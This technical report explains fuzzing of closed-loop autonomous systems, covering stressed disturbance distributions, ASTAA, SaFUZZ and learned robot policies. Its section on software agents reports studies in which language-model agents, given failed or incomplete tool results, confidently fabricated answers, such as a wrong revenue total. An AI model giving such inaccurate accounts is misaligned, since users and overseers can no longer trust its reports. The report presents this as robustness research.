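# Fuzzing closed-loop autonomous systems with off-nominal disturbances

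## Fuzzing, feedback loops and disturbances

Fuzzing tests software by running it many times on random input and keeping the inputs that make it fail. Barton Miller and two colleagues named the method at the end of the 1980s, when they used it to crash ordinary command-line programs. Engineers have since applied it to machines that sense and react, such as cars, drones, aircraft and robots. For these machines, the random input is a sequence of gusts, sensor errors, delays or moves by other drivers, which a simulator applies while the machine operates. The failure is usually a collision or a lane departure, which can happen while the software keeps running normally.

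The system under test is the machine, or the controller or learned policy that steers it. A disturbance is anything that testers can vary and the system does not choose. It is off-nominal when testers draw it from a harsher distribution than the one they expect in use. For example, in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers and Russell Bernal (2026) fuzzed the onboard decision logic of a real small-drone system in simulation. They varied the timing of events and the conditions around the aircraft, and found several points of failure that the system's developers had missed. They then checked the outcomes on physical drones in the field.

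### Random strings and Unix utilities

People tested programs with random input before the practice was called fuzzing. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), a thesis on fuzzing tools, dates it to the punch cards of the 1950s. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) ran the systematic experiment in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. It began when one of them was working from home over a dial-up line and rain put stray characters on the line. The characters kept crashing basic utilities that should have rejected them with an error message. Miller's project page at the University of Wisconsin-Madison still has the sheet from autumn 1988 listing the problem as a project for a graduate class.

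The group wrote a program called fuzz that produced a stream of random characters, up to 100,000 in the standard tests, and piped it into one utility after another. A second program simulated a terminal so that they could test screen editors and other interactive software the same way. They tried 88 utilities on seven versions of Unix, though they had tested only one program on one of those versions. On the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. The lowest failure rate, 12 programs out of 49, was for IBM's AIX, which had been through commercial product testing. The rate for Sun's system was less than a percentage point higher.

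Most of the causes were common mistakes, such as writing past the end of an array or failing to check for the end of a file. A few were mistakes nobody would have thought to test for. For example, the string "!o%8f" crashed one version of the C shell. The shell interpreted the exclamation mark as an instruction to repeat an earlier command beginning with "o%8f". When it found none, it included those characters in an error message and passed the message to a printing routine. The routine treated "%8f" as an instruction to print a number, but the shell hadn't supplied one.

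The tests needed very little equipment. The generator used no information about the program being tested. A short script started each utility, supplied the input and checked for a core file, the memory dump that Unix leaves behind when a program crashes. If the script found one, it saved the file together with the input that caused the crash. The generator also accepted a seed for its random numbers, so anyone could repeat a test exactly. Miller and colleagues used "a coarse notion of correctness", counting a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, so nobody had to work out the right output. This meant that a program passed even if it printed rubbish, as long as it exited normally. They also acknowledged that they could not estimate how many bugs remained.

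The original fuzzing method still finds bugs. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) applied the original tools, updated for modern C, to ten Linux utilities. It tested the maintained, human-written release of each utility and a new version that AI agents had written from the documentation. Together with a newer fuzzer that uses feedback from earlier runs, the tools exposed 24 distinct failures, 19 in the human-written versions and 5 in the AI-written ones. Plain random input accounted for 11 of the 24. One crash, in the shell dash, happened because the program read a byte as a signed number and used the negative result as a table index, a mistake already listed in the 1989 catalogue.

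Even the crash-or-hang test takes some judgement. The calculator dc reads a short run of letters such as "EEEEE" as a large number, and if an exponentiation sign follows, it starts computing a result with hundreds of thousands of digits. The calculation would finish given enough time and memory, but Shafique and colleagues counted it as a hang.

### The closed loop

In those tests, the characters sent to the utility did not depend on how it had handled earlier ones. When an autonomous car steers left, however, its camera's view of the road changes, and the next steering command depends on that new view. This is called a closed loop, because the system's actions change the environment and therefore what the system senses next.

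Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, break the loop into steps. At time t the environment is in some state s(t), for instance the positions and speeds of every vehicle on a stretch of road. The sensors turn that state into an observation o(t). The system under test chooses an action a(t) on the basis of the observation, and the action moves the environment to its next state, s(t+1). A disturbance w(t) can enter at any of these points:

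- o(t) = h(s(t), w(t)), where w might be noise in a sensor reading
- a(t) = π(o(t), w(t)), where w might be a random choice inside the system itself
- s(t+1) = g(s(t), a(t), w(t)), where w might be a gust or another driver's swerve

The tester controls only w. A Stanford AI Lab overview of the field lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and the weather as typical disturbances. A disturbance need not change from step to step. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), runs differ only in the environment in which the system is placed, and there is no further uncertainty once a run begins.

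One simulation from start to end is a run. If the disturbances carry all the randomness, the whole run collapses into a single function. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, hold the system and its environment fixed, so that a sequence of disturbances goes in and a sequence of states comes out:

s = f(w), with w = [w(0), w(1), …] and s = [s(0), s(1), …]

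This puts the tester in a position similar to Miller's. The tester can treat the function as a black box, running it without knowing or reasoning about how it works inside. The recorded disturbances replace the saved input file, since replaying them reproduces the failure. But the space of possible inputs is larger. Even ten possible gust strengths at each of 50 steps give 10^50 sequences, and a realistic simulator has several continuous disturbances at every step.

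### Specifications and safety margins

The crash detector does not carry over. Driving software can steer smoothly into a barrier without a single error in its log, so someone has to write down what counts as failure. That statement is the specification, a precise requirement that a run must satisfy, and a failure is a run that violates it. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation. For the whole of the flight, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. In the notation of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how signals behave over time, with d_h and d_v for the two distances, the rule reads

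always not (d_h < 500 and d_v < 100)

The rule is broken only when two aircraft are too close both horizontally and vertically. Aircraft routinely pass over one another with almost no horizontal separation, which the rule permits as long as they are at least 100 feet apart in height.

A specification in this form gives both a pass or fail verdict and a number measuring how far the run stayed from violating the rule. The literature calls this number robustness, and this report calls it the safety margin. A run with a negative margin has failed. For the separation rule, the margin at any moment is the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100, because either distance alone is enough to keep the aircraft legal. The margin of the whole run is the smallest of these values. Two aircraft 400 feet apart horizontally and 250 feet apart vertically have a margin of 150 feet. If one descends until the vertical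 gap is 60 feet, the margin drops to −40 feet and the run fails, even if the aircraft move apart again a second later.

The margin is easy to compute but can mislead. If the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, the margin is 1,500, which looks comfortable but doesn't reflect that they are at nearly the same height and may be closing fast. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate the measure, and mention rescaling as a remedy, though it requires knowing each quantity's range in advance. For simple collision avoidance, many testers instead use the miss distance, which is the gap at the point of closest approach. A fuzzer that draws every test independently needs only the sign of the margin, but its size becomes useful when a search tries to move towards failure.

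### A lane-keeping example

A car small enough to analyse by hand can carry these definitions. Let x(t) be its distance from the centre of the lane in metres, positive to the left and negative to the right. At each step the controller removes 20% of the offset and a gust of wind adds a push w(t):

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + w(t)

The car starts in the centre, so x(0) = 0. The gusts are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 m. A run lasts 50 steps and fails if the car ends more than 0.75 m from the centre, so the safety margin is 0.75 − |x(50)|.

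The state is the offset, the sensor reads it perfectly, the action is a correction of −0.2 x(t), and the gusts are the only disturbance. Applying the rule 50 times gives the function from disturbances to outcome explicitly:

x(50) = w(49) + 0.8 w(48) + 0.64 w(47) + … + 0.8^49 w(0)

Each gust moves the car's final position 20% less than an equal gust one step later. A push of 0.3 m at the last step shifts the final position by the full amount, while the same push at the first step shifts it by about five thousandths of a millimetre, because the controller has had 49 steps to correct it. A tester who wants this car to fail therefore has to consider the timing of the gusts as well as their strength.

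Without a controller, the 50 gusts would add up, the final offset would have a standard deviation of 0.1 × √50, or 0.71 m, and about 29% of runs would fail. Feedback from the controller reduces the standard deviation to 0.1/√(1 − 0.8²), or 0.167 m, so the limit of 0.75 m is 4.5 standard deviations from the mean.

To keep the arithmetic simple, the specification checks only step 50, so a car that drifted 0.9 m off centre at step 30 and then came back would pass. A rule covering every step would be more sensible for a real car.

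### Three tasks

Testing checks some runs, while verification proves that every possible run satisfies the specification. *Co-simulation-based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two before turning to a ship's collision-avoidance system, which is too complex for exhaustive proof and may have components that can't be inspected. The paper instead adopts three tasks from Corso and colleagues that stop short of proof. Each task has a different answer for the lane-keeping car.

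Falsification is the task of finding any disturbance sequence, however unlikely, that makes the system violate its specification. This is easy for the car. If the wind pushes it 0.16 m to the left at every step, it reaches 0.80 m and the run fails.

A second task is to find the most likely failure, which requires a probability model of the disturbances expected in use. This model is called the nominal distribution and is usually written p. In the example, p is the normal distribution of the gusts, so a sequence becomes less likely as the sum of its squared gusts grows. The most likely failure therefore has its largest gusts at the end, where they have the most effect. The last gust is 0.27 m, the one before it is 0.22 m, the one before that is 0.17 m, and so on, shrinking by a fifth with each step back in time, with a tiny amount added to cross the line. This sequence has a probability density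 more than 10^23 times that of the steady push. Both sequences are valid counterexamples, but an engineer deciding what to repair would learn much more from the gusts that build up at the end.

The remaining task is to estimate the total probability of all failures. For the car, this can be calculated exactly from the normal distribution and is about 6.8 in a million, or one run in 147,000. For a real system, the obvious method is direct sampling, which draws disturbances from the nominal distribution and counts how many runs fail. The number of runs needed rises as the system gets safer. Delecki and colleagues note that estimating a failure probability of around one in a billion this way may take billions of runs.

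Fuzzing is used for falsification, which means finding a run in which the system fails. One such run is enough, and failures do not have to occur as often in the test as they would on the road. A fuzzer can therefore draw its gusts from a stressed distribution, which is harsher than the nominal one, and reach its first failure after far fewer than 147,000 runs.

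## Adapting fuzzing to sensors, agents and environments

Miller and colleagues could pipe any characters into a utility, and nothing in the utility cancelled them. An autonomous system has a controller that cancels disturbances, so the effects of random input at one interface mostly fade before they cause harm. Testers need disturbances whose effects outlast the controller's corrections, and they have to apply them while the rest of the system runs normally.

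### How feedback absorbs a disturbance

In the lane-keeping example, feedback reduces the spread of the final offset only about fourfold, but this cuts the failure rate from about 29% to about 7 in a million because the tails of a normal distribution thin out so fast.

One gust alone has almost no chance of causing a failure. At the last step, it would have to be 0.75 m, or 7.5 standard deviations. Ten steps earlier, it would have to be about 7 m, because only 11% of it (0.8^10) remains at the end.

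A steady push drives the car off course much more easily. If every gust equals c, the car drifts until the correction cancels the push, at 0.2x = c, or x = 5c. Any steady push above 0.15 m per step therefore takes the car past 0.75 m. A single gust of 0.15 m is not unusual. It is 1.5 standard deviations, and about 7% of all gusts are at least that strong to the left. But random wind almost never produces fifty of them in a row.

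A faulty sensor can cause the same failure without any wind. Suppose the sensor reads x + b in place of x, where b is a fixed error. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.2(x(t) + b) + w(t) = 0.8 x(t) − 0.2b + w(t)

The error acts as a steady push of −0.2b, and the car settles at x = −b, where the sensor reads zero, so the controller makes no further correction. An error just over 0.75 m is enough for failure.

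When b is 0.75 m and the usual gusts are added, about half the runs fail. If the fuzzer instead draws a new sensor error at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.75 m, the errors largely cancel and only about 1.3% of runs fail. A fuzzer that redraws everything at every step will therefore hardly ever test for a lasting bias. The tester has to include the bias as a separate disturbance that the fuzzer draws once and holds for the whole run.

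### Interception and ASTAA

In *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018) describe ASTAA, a tool they built at Carnegie Mellon University and applied over five years to 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles. ASTAA grew out of Ballista, an earlier tool that called operating-system functions with values from a dictionary of awkward inputs, such as null pointers and the largest possible integer. Ballista found 57 functions where a single bad call crashed the whole operating system.

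Single bad calls work less well on robots, for reasons that Hutchison and colleagues trace to four properties of autonomy software:

- It is stateful. A robot builds up a map and follows a mission, and many of its modules respond to nothing until they have exchanged start-up messages.
- It is temporal. A robot may drive to a point, gather data there and use the data to choose the next point, so the order and timing of inputs matter.
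- It is distributed. Separate modules for perception, planning and wheel control send each other messages over a network.
- It is cyber-physical. The software moves real machinery, which makes most failures a safety matter, and each sensor reading helps to determine the next movement.

If a tester sends a module entirely made-up messages, the module's output no longer affects its input. A made-up position report, for example, doesn't depend on where the robot's last command took it. This breaks the loop, so the test can't show how the loop handles an occasional bad reading.

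ASTAA intercepts messages that the running system has just sent and changes selected fields in them. A test consists of rules of the form "for all messages of type A on channel X between two times, set field f to value v". ASTAA picks the times at random and takes the value from a dictionary of exceptional values for that type of field. One is NaN ("not a number"), which computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. All other fields and messages pass through unchanged, so the robot keeps operating and the loop stays closed.

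ASTAA also monitors safety rules, which testers take from the system's documentation. For example, the system must not move while the emergency stop is on, and the fans must not be off for more than 10 seconds while the motors are running. About 69% of the bugs the team analysed caused crashes or hangs, but many of the systems came without safety rules, so testers could find only crashes and hangs in them. In one system with safety rules, 64% of the bugs broke a rule without causing a crash or hang.

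One robot's software checked whether its speed exceeded a limit. Such a comparison with NaN is always false, so when the speed reading became NaN, the check never triggered and the robot sped up indefinitely. Another vehicle could exceed its speed limit only in reverse, because its software compared the limit with a negative speed. A third bug let a robot arm hit its own base. The developers dismissed the report because they thought the input implausible, then triggered the bug by accident a few weeks later and damaged an expensive tool on the end of the arm.

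The analysis covers more than 150 bugs from 11 projects. One bad value in one field was enough to trigger 42% of them, and another 22% needed several altered fields in a single message. Only 12 bugs (8%) needed repeated bad data.

In the lane-keeping example, a single disturbance fades because the controller removes 20% of any offset, whatever caused it. A bad value can persist much longer in software. If a filter averages each new reading with its own previous output, one NaN makes every later output NaN too, because any arithmetic with NaN gives NaN.

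Some bugs that a small change to a message could trigger appeared only when as many as 10 to 14 fields met certain conditions. Normal operation supplied most of those values, which a fuzzer that generated the whole message from scratch would be unlikely to produce. Of the 133 bugs that the team could classify by whether they depended on other messages, 74 did. Of these, 36 needed start-up messages beforehand, 14 needed further messages afterwards to make the effect visible, and 24 needed both.

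These figures are only indirect evidence for interception, because Hutchison and colleagues did not compare it with simpler tools on the same systems. More than half of the project's bugs came from testing subsystems, which often have no feedback loop and can be tested with altered recordings. Interception is also harder to set up, since the tester has to reroute network messages through the tool.

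### Where disturbances enter

ASTAA can alter anything sent in a message. Other disturbances act on the machine, on its surroundings or through the people in charge of it. The table adds one disturbance of each kind to the lane-keeping example, which already includes ordinary gusts. Without these added disturbances, 0.0007% of runs fail.

| Entry point | Change to the lane-keeping example | Runs that fail |
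|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The reading is 0.3 m too high throughout | 0.35% |
| Actuator | The steering delivers half of each correction | 0.11% |
| Timing | The controller acts on the offset from four steps earlier | 0.5% |
| Weather | A crosswind adds 0.05 m at every step | 0.13% |
| Other agents | A lorry alongside adds 0.1 m at each of the last five steps | 0.65% |
| Human commands | The driver switches the controller off for the last ten steps | 3.6% |

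The sizes of the changes are arbitrary, so the table cannot be used to rank the entry points. But none of the changes is extreme, and each raises the failure rate more than a hundredfold. The timing failure follows from the rule x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.2x(t−4) + w(t). The controller starts correcting a gust four steps late and keeps correcting after the car has returned to the centre, which pushes it to the other side. The standard deviation of the final offset rises from 0.17 m to 0.27 m, though the wind and the strength of the correction are unchanged.

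Unlike the weather, other agents react to the system being tested. If a tester fixes another driver's path in advance, that driver may run into the test car after it brakes, and the tester learns little about the car from the crash. The tester can avoid this by modelling the driver's ordinary behaviour and using the disturbance to alter it, for instance by adding a swerve or delaying braking.

Existing fuzzers for robots and drones vary different inputs. The robot fuzzer PHYS-FUZZ varies physical attributes such as trajectories. Zhu, Skapars and colleagues (2024) worked with four drone fuzzers in *SAFLITE*. PGFuzz picks autopilot settings and commands, while the other three change the number, size and position of obstacles. Using PGFuzz with their own addition, Zhu and colleagues found a bug in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. A drone hovering in hold mode received a command to reposition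 and flew off to the north-west, although the autopilot was still in hold mode.

### Commands and mode changes on a small drone

SaFUZZ, the small-drone fuzzer by Chambers and Russell Bernal, focuses on faults of this kind. Their search-and-rescue drone runs two layers of software, each with its own state. The application moves through stages such as takeoff, flying to a waypoint, hovering and landing. Below it, the PX4 autopilot has modes that determine whose commands it follows. A human pilot can intervene by remote control. A command that is harmless at one moment can cause a problem a second later, so sending random commands at random times would miss most of the interesting combinations of commands and states.

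To use SaFUZZ, testers first list hazards, such as the drone ignoring a pilot who tries to take over. For each group of hazards, they specify what to vary: the stage of the flight, the autopilot mode, the pilot's command, the delay before it arrives, and the wind, GPS and compass conditions. They also choose a mission that takes the drone through the necessary stages. SaFUZZ runs the mission in simulation, waits until the drone reaches the chosen stage and mode, and then sends the command after a random delay.

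SaFUZZ uses a decision tree to mark each run as a pass, a fail or an invalid test, because mission completion is a poor measure of success here. A drone that finishes its mission even though the pilot has taken control has failed the test. A test is invalid if the intended conditions never occurred or the command arrived too late. Building the tree took about six hours, and later repairs took another hour or two.

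The team ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours, and 77 of them failed. Grouping similar failures left 11 cases to investigate. Seven were faults in how the drone handled states and modes, and one was a fault in the autopilot. The other three were false alarms, because the decision tree did not account for the autopilot treating two of its modes as the same.

One of the faults appeared when a pilot tried to take over during takeoff. Chambers and Russell Bernal repeated the test 20 times for each of three ranges of delay. The drone never responded to commands sent within the first second, and it failed to respond to 65% of those sent between one and five seconds. After five seconds it always responded. The autopilot began takeoff in one mode and then switched to another, and it accepted the command reliably only after the switch. The developers had not known this. A tester who waited more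 than five seconds would have concluded that the takeover worked.

The team then tried six of the faults on a real six-rotor drone, and four recurred. In one test, the drone began to land on command, then aborted the landing and flew to its next waypoint. In another, it kept switching between landing and autonomous flight and nearly crashed before the pilot intervened. The two faults that did not recur both involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross, and the team suspects that the simulator models geofences poorly.

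The drone's developers had meanwhile continued their usual testing for 18 months, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights, and found only one of the seven faults in state and mode handling. This is good evidence that SaFUZZ can find faults that ordinary testing misses, though it comes from a single drone system, which the same research group built. The study did not compare SaFUZZ with another fuzzer.

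### Learned robot policies

Many newer robots use a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Nobody wrote its control rule, so testers can't calculate which disturbances it will tolerate. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well nine policies controlling a simulated robot arm tolerate disturbances. The study kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot and its setup in 11 ways, including the camera's position, the calibration between camera and arm, the strength of the motors and the control rate. Each change had five levels of severity, and the study took 881,500 runs.

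The eight policies that attempted every group of tasks succeeded 93.2% of the time without any changes. Success fell to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the harshest. Ten of the 11 changes stayed fixed throughout a run, like the constant sensor error in the lane-keeping example. At the middle level, moving the main camera lowered success the most, to 44.8%. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found a similar weakness in six policies, which averaged 58% success under camera changes and 60% under changes to the robot. Changes in lighting had little effect.

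The remaining change, random noise in the arm position that the policy received, made almost no difference at the middle level. Most of the policies relied on the camera images and made little use of the reported position, and three of the nine didn't use it at all. The arm's low-level controller also still had the true position. The small effect therefore doesn't show that feedback averaged out the errors, as it does for the car. When Cui and colleagues added noise of 2 cm to the controller's position estimate, one policy's success rate fell to 47%, compared with 96% when only the reported position was noisy. The same sensor error can be harmless or severe depending on which part of the loop receives it.

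Calibration errors also affected some policies much more than others. Most of the policies output a movement relative to the arm's current position, so errors can add up if every command is rotated by a few degrees. One policy, X-VLA, outputs a target position instead, so each new step reduces the remaining error. It succeeded 96.8% of the time with rotated commands and 97.6% without, but it did badly when the camera moved. Cui and colleagues note that X-VLA also had different training data, so its output format may not fully explain its tolerance of rotated commands.

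Timing had some of the largest effects. The policies had learned to control the arm 20 times a second, and at 5 times a second their average success was 15%. One of them carried out eight actions for each new set of images, so at the slower rate it received new images every 1.6 seconds. Giving it four times as long to finish restored about a fifth of its normal success rate, whereas giving it new images every 0.4 seconds restored 80%. In a pilot experiment, a 0.4-second delay in carrying out commands reduced the same policy's success from 97% to 1%. The team left delays out of the final score because the surrounding software could remove the problem by waiting for the arm to settle and then planning again.

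The team also had to check that the tasks were still possible at the new control rates. They replayed recorded commands with adjusted timing, but the replays failed even under mild changes. They then wrote a controller that followed the recorded path but checked the arm's true position at every step, and it passed 14 of the 20 conditions. Some of the policies succeeded under the remaining six, so the tasks were possible under those conditions too.

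Checking only whether a robot completes its task can miss safety failures. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two types of policy on six tasks with eight kinds of disturbance, such as hiding the target object, swapping roles in the instruction, reducing friction and delaying one arm. They checked safety rules separately from task completion and found 82 runs that completed the task but broke a safety rule. In one example, a robot passing an object from one arm to the other let go before the second arm was ready.

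Tian and colleagues also checked that each disturbance had taken effect. In a closed loop, it may not. For example, a disturbance to a handover does nothing if the robot never reaches the handover. They planned tests for 74 combinations of task, policy and disturbance, and obtained valid evidence for 63. A fuzzer that skipped this check would count some undisturbed runs as evidence of robustness.

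### Software agents and their tools

A language-model agent that uses tools also works in a closed loop. It might read a file or query a database, then use the result to decide what to do next, so the tool's output serves as a sensor reading. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disturbed single tool calls at four points: the tool descriptions, the user's request, the tool's output and the conditions under which the tool ran. Across 15,456 tests on seven models, disturbing the output did the most harm.

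*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) covers longer tasks with real files and databases. Its software waits for an agent to make a particular tool call and then introduces one of nine faults, such as a timeout, a refusal of access or an incomplete result. Four agents completed 2,100 runs with a fault scheduled, though in 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. The agents recovered and gave the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. In 6% to 26%, they confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer. None of the four agents used one of the strongest models available in late 2026.

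Incomplete results were the most dangerous fault, leading to a fabricated answer in 38% of runs, compared with 6% to 16% for the other eight faults. In one case, an agent received only half the rows of a table, with no sign in the tool's response that any were missing, and reported a total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The car with the biased sensor has a similar problem, because the controller has nothing to correct when the sensor reads zero. The agents usually reported a refusal of access, which is hard to mistake for data.

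Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the model does. By their calculation, though, the fault accounts for about 6% of the variation and the model for about 4%, so neither predicts a single run well. They also tried having a second model supervise the agent and a program check the figures in the final answer against the tools' actual output. This reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%.

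*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method very close to ASTAA's. Software between the agent and its tools alters some responses and lets the rest through. The method also controls whether the agent can recover. In some runs the original tool works if the agent tries again, in others the agent has to switch to a different tool, and in the rest the task cannot be solved. Without this control, an agent that repeats every failed call can look robust simply because the fault happened to clear.

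Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, giving each tool call a 40% chance of a fault, up to a limit for each run. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. They describe this fault setting as deliberately severe, and the one model they retested with fewer faults did better.

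## Nominal and stressed disturbance distributions

A fuzzer's stressed distribution q is deliberately harsher than the nominal distribution p, like the severe fault setting that Chen and colleagues chose for software agents. For the lane-keeping car, q could keep the gusts independent but raise their standard deviation from 0.1 m to 0.3 m.

### Where the nominal distribution comes from

Testers build p from expert knowledge or learn it from data, as Corso and colleagues explain. A sensor's data sheet is often the easiest source. If it gives an error of 0.5 m at 95% confidence and the errors are roughly normal, the standard deviation is 0.5/1.96, or about 0.26 m. Logs from earlier operation can supply gusts and delays, and traffic records can supply other vehicles' speeds and the gaps between them. In aviation, *Derivation of Trajectory Predictor Input Distributions from Observed Data* (Rudnyk,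 Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2018) uses such records for software that predicts aircraft paths. For a new machine with no logs, testers must rely more on expert estimates.

The distribution can also depend on the current state. For example, another driver is more likely to brake when the gap ahead is small, so a model that ignores the gap will make the driver brake at unlikely moments.

Small errors in p can change the failure rate greatly. If the standard deviation of the car's gusts is actually 0.11 m, its failure rate is six times the 6.8 in a million calculated earlier. Dependence between gusts matters even more. If successive gusts have a correlation of 0.3, the failure rate is about 60 times higher, although a histogram of individual gusts would look exactly the same. Lipkis and Agogino criticize direct sampling in general for this sensitivity to p in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems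 with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, a 2025 workshop paper from NASA Ames Research Center. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* covers fitting and checking models before falsification.

### Off-nominal, invalid and impossible

An off-nominal gust is still valid data, whereas an invalid input breaks the rules for the data itself. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, recommend feeding a vehicle's software both valid and invalid values, such as NaN in place of a number or a corrupted network message, and call this a specialised form of fuzzing. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Stress Testing Autonomous Systems*, a description of ASTAA, adds out-of-range readings and inputs that cause a division by zero. Invalid inputs can occur in real use, for example when a faulty sensor produces NaN. But a normal distribution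 never produces NaN, however wide it is, so the tester has to add it as a separate event.

Some disturbances are numerically valid but physically impossible, such as a gust that moves the car 10 m sideways in one step. We learn nothing useful about the controller from a crash under such a disturbance.

Adversarial disturbances are chosen by looking at the system and picking whatever will harm it, but they can still be mild. For example, a 0.1 m wind disturbance that always pushes the car away from the centre of the lane, whichever side the car is on, is adversarial even though each gust is ordinary.

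Some disturbances are valid and possible but fall outside the system's intended operating conditions, such as ice for a car approved only for dry roads. A crash on ice may show that the car should not have driven, but it doesn't show that the car fails in the conditions it was designed for.

Aerospace engineers use "off-nominal" more broadly. In *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation*, by He, Lee and Davies, the term covers flying a damaged aircraft. In *Validation and Verification of Future Integrated Safety-Critical Systems Operating under Off-Nominal Conditions*, Belcastro notes that the causes of accidents in which pilots lose control more often act in combination than alone. That is a reason to stress several disturbances in the same run, even if each looks manageable on its own.

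### Twelve ordinary gusts

Suppose twelve gusts in a row each push the car at least 0.1 m (one standard deviation) to the left. About 16% of all gusts do this, so no check on individual gusts would flag any of them. But the chance that twelve particular gusts all do it is 0.16^12, or about 3 in 10 billion. If these are the last twelve gusts of the run, they leave the car 0.71 m off centre on average, and more than a quarter of such runs fail.

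The leftward gusts are harsh because they persist in one direction. If the twelve gusts instead alternated between left and right, again with at least 0.1 m each, the sequence would have exactly the same probability but would leave the car only about 0.08 m off centre on average. Any pattern specified in enough detail is improbable, so low probability can't be what makes a disturbance sequence off-nominal or harsh.

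The definition therefore works better for distributions than for single sequences. A distribution is stressed if it makes some harmful feature, such as strength or persistence, more common than it would be in use, though any one sample from it might also have come from p. A distribution can be stressed even if every individual value is ordinary, because the order of the values alone can cause harm.

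*Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, a 2025 JuliaCon talk, gives an example in which a series of observation errors misleads a collision-avoidance controller until two aircraft collide. The talk uses methods from *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026), a textbook available as a free PDF. The book covers falsification, failure probability estimation and formal methods.

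### Recipes for a stressed distribution

The table shows six recipes applied to the car, where σ is the nominal standard deviation of 0.1 m. Under the nominal distribution, 0.0007% of runs fail.

| Recipe | Gusts in the lane-keeping example | Runs that fail | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the distribution | Normal with standard deviation kσ, here with k = 3 | 13% | Several strong gusts near the end |
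| Use heavier tails | Cauchy, with density proportional to 1/(1 + (w/0.067)²) | 27% | One enormous gust |
| Sample uniformly | Any value from −0.3 m to 0.3 m, all equally likely | 0.6% | Many fairly strong gusts near the end |
| Raise the rate of a rare event | Nominal, but a lorry passes at the end of half the runs | 0.3% | The lorry together with ordinary wind |
| Hold a value constant | One nominal gust, repeated at all 50 steps | 13% | A steady push of more than 0.15 m |
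| Draw from a list of extremes | −0.3 m, 0 or 0.3 m, all equally likely | 6% | Several extreme gusts the same way near the end |

The failure rates depend on arbitrary settings, so they can't be used to rank the recipes. The last column matters more, because a tester who uses only one recipe will mostly see one kind of failure.

Widening is the simplest recipe because it has a single setting. Sun, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Fast statistical analysis of rare circuit failure events via scaled-sigma sampling*, use it to study rare failures in memory cells and similar circuits by scaling up the standard deviation of manufacturing variations. But widening does little to make gusts persist in one direction. With k = 3, the chance that the last twelve gusts all push at least 0.1 m to the left is about 6 in a million. No value of k can raise this chance above 1 in 4,096, because each gust is still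 equally likely to push right.

Holding one gust constant raises that chance to 16%. Each gust, taken alone, still follows the nominal distribution exactly, yet the car fails as often as it does when the tester triples the standard deviation. For something between independent gusts and a constant push, the tester can make each gust depend on the one before:

w(t+1) = ρ w(t) + √(1 − ρ²) σ ε(t)

Here ε(t) is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and ρ sets how long a gust lasts. The square root keeps the standard deviation of individual gusts at σ. With ρ = 0.9, about 7% of runs fail.

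Heavier tails produce isolated shocks. The Cauchy distribution in the table has the same median gust size as the nominal one, 0.067 m, but its tails are so heavy that about 19% of runs contain a gust of more than 10 m. A tester would need to cut it off at some limit. NASA's *MCG verification 2020* (2020), the documentation of a simulation tool, lists three ways to limit a normal distribution: by a fixed range, by distance from the mean, or by a number of standard deviations. A fixed range is the safest choice for fuzzing. If the limit is three standard deviations, tripling the standard deviation also triples the limit, which can let impossible gusts back in.

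Uniform sampling draws values from a fixed range, with every value equally likely. This is useful when nobody knows the shape of p but an engineer can say what range is possible. It cannot find a failure that requires a stronger gust than the range allows.

When a disturbance either happens or doesn't, the tester can make it happen more often. Suppose the lorry from the previous section, which adds 0.1 m at each of the last five steps, would pass at that moment in only one run out of 10,000. Direct sampling would produce a failure involving the lorry about once in 1.5 million runs. If the tester makes the lorry appear in half the runs, such a failure occurs about once in 300. The wind and the push from the lorry are still realistic, so the failures are easy to interpret.

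A list of extremes resembles ASTAA's dictionary of exceptional values, though the list in the table contains only valid ones. It is well suited to finding mistakes at the edges of a range, because every run uses an extreme value. But it can't find a fault that occurs only at an intermediate value, such as 0.17 m.

### Choosing k

Increasing k produces more failures but makes the wind less realistic. Testers can use short pilot runs to choose a k that balances the two. The table shows the car's expected behavior.

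| k | Failures per 100 runs | Gusts over 0.3 m in each run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 7 |
| 3 | 13 | 16 |
| 5 | 37 | 27 |

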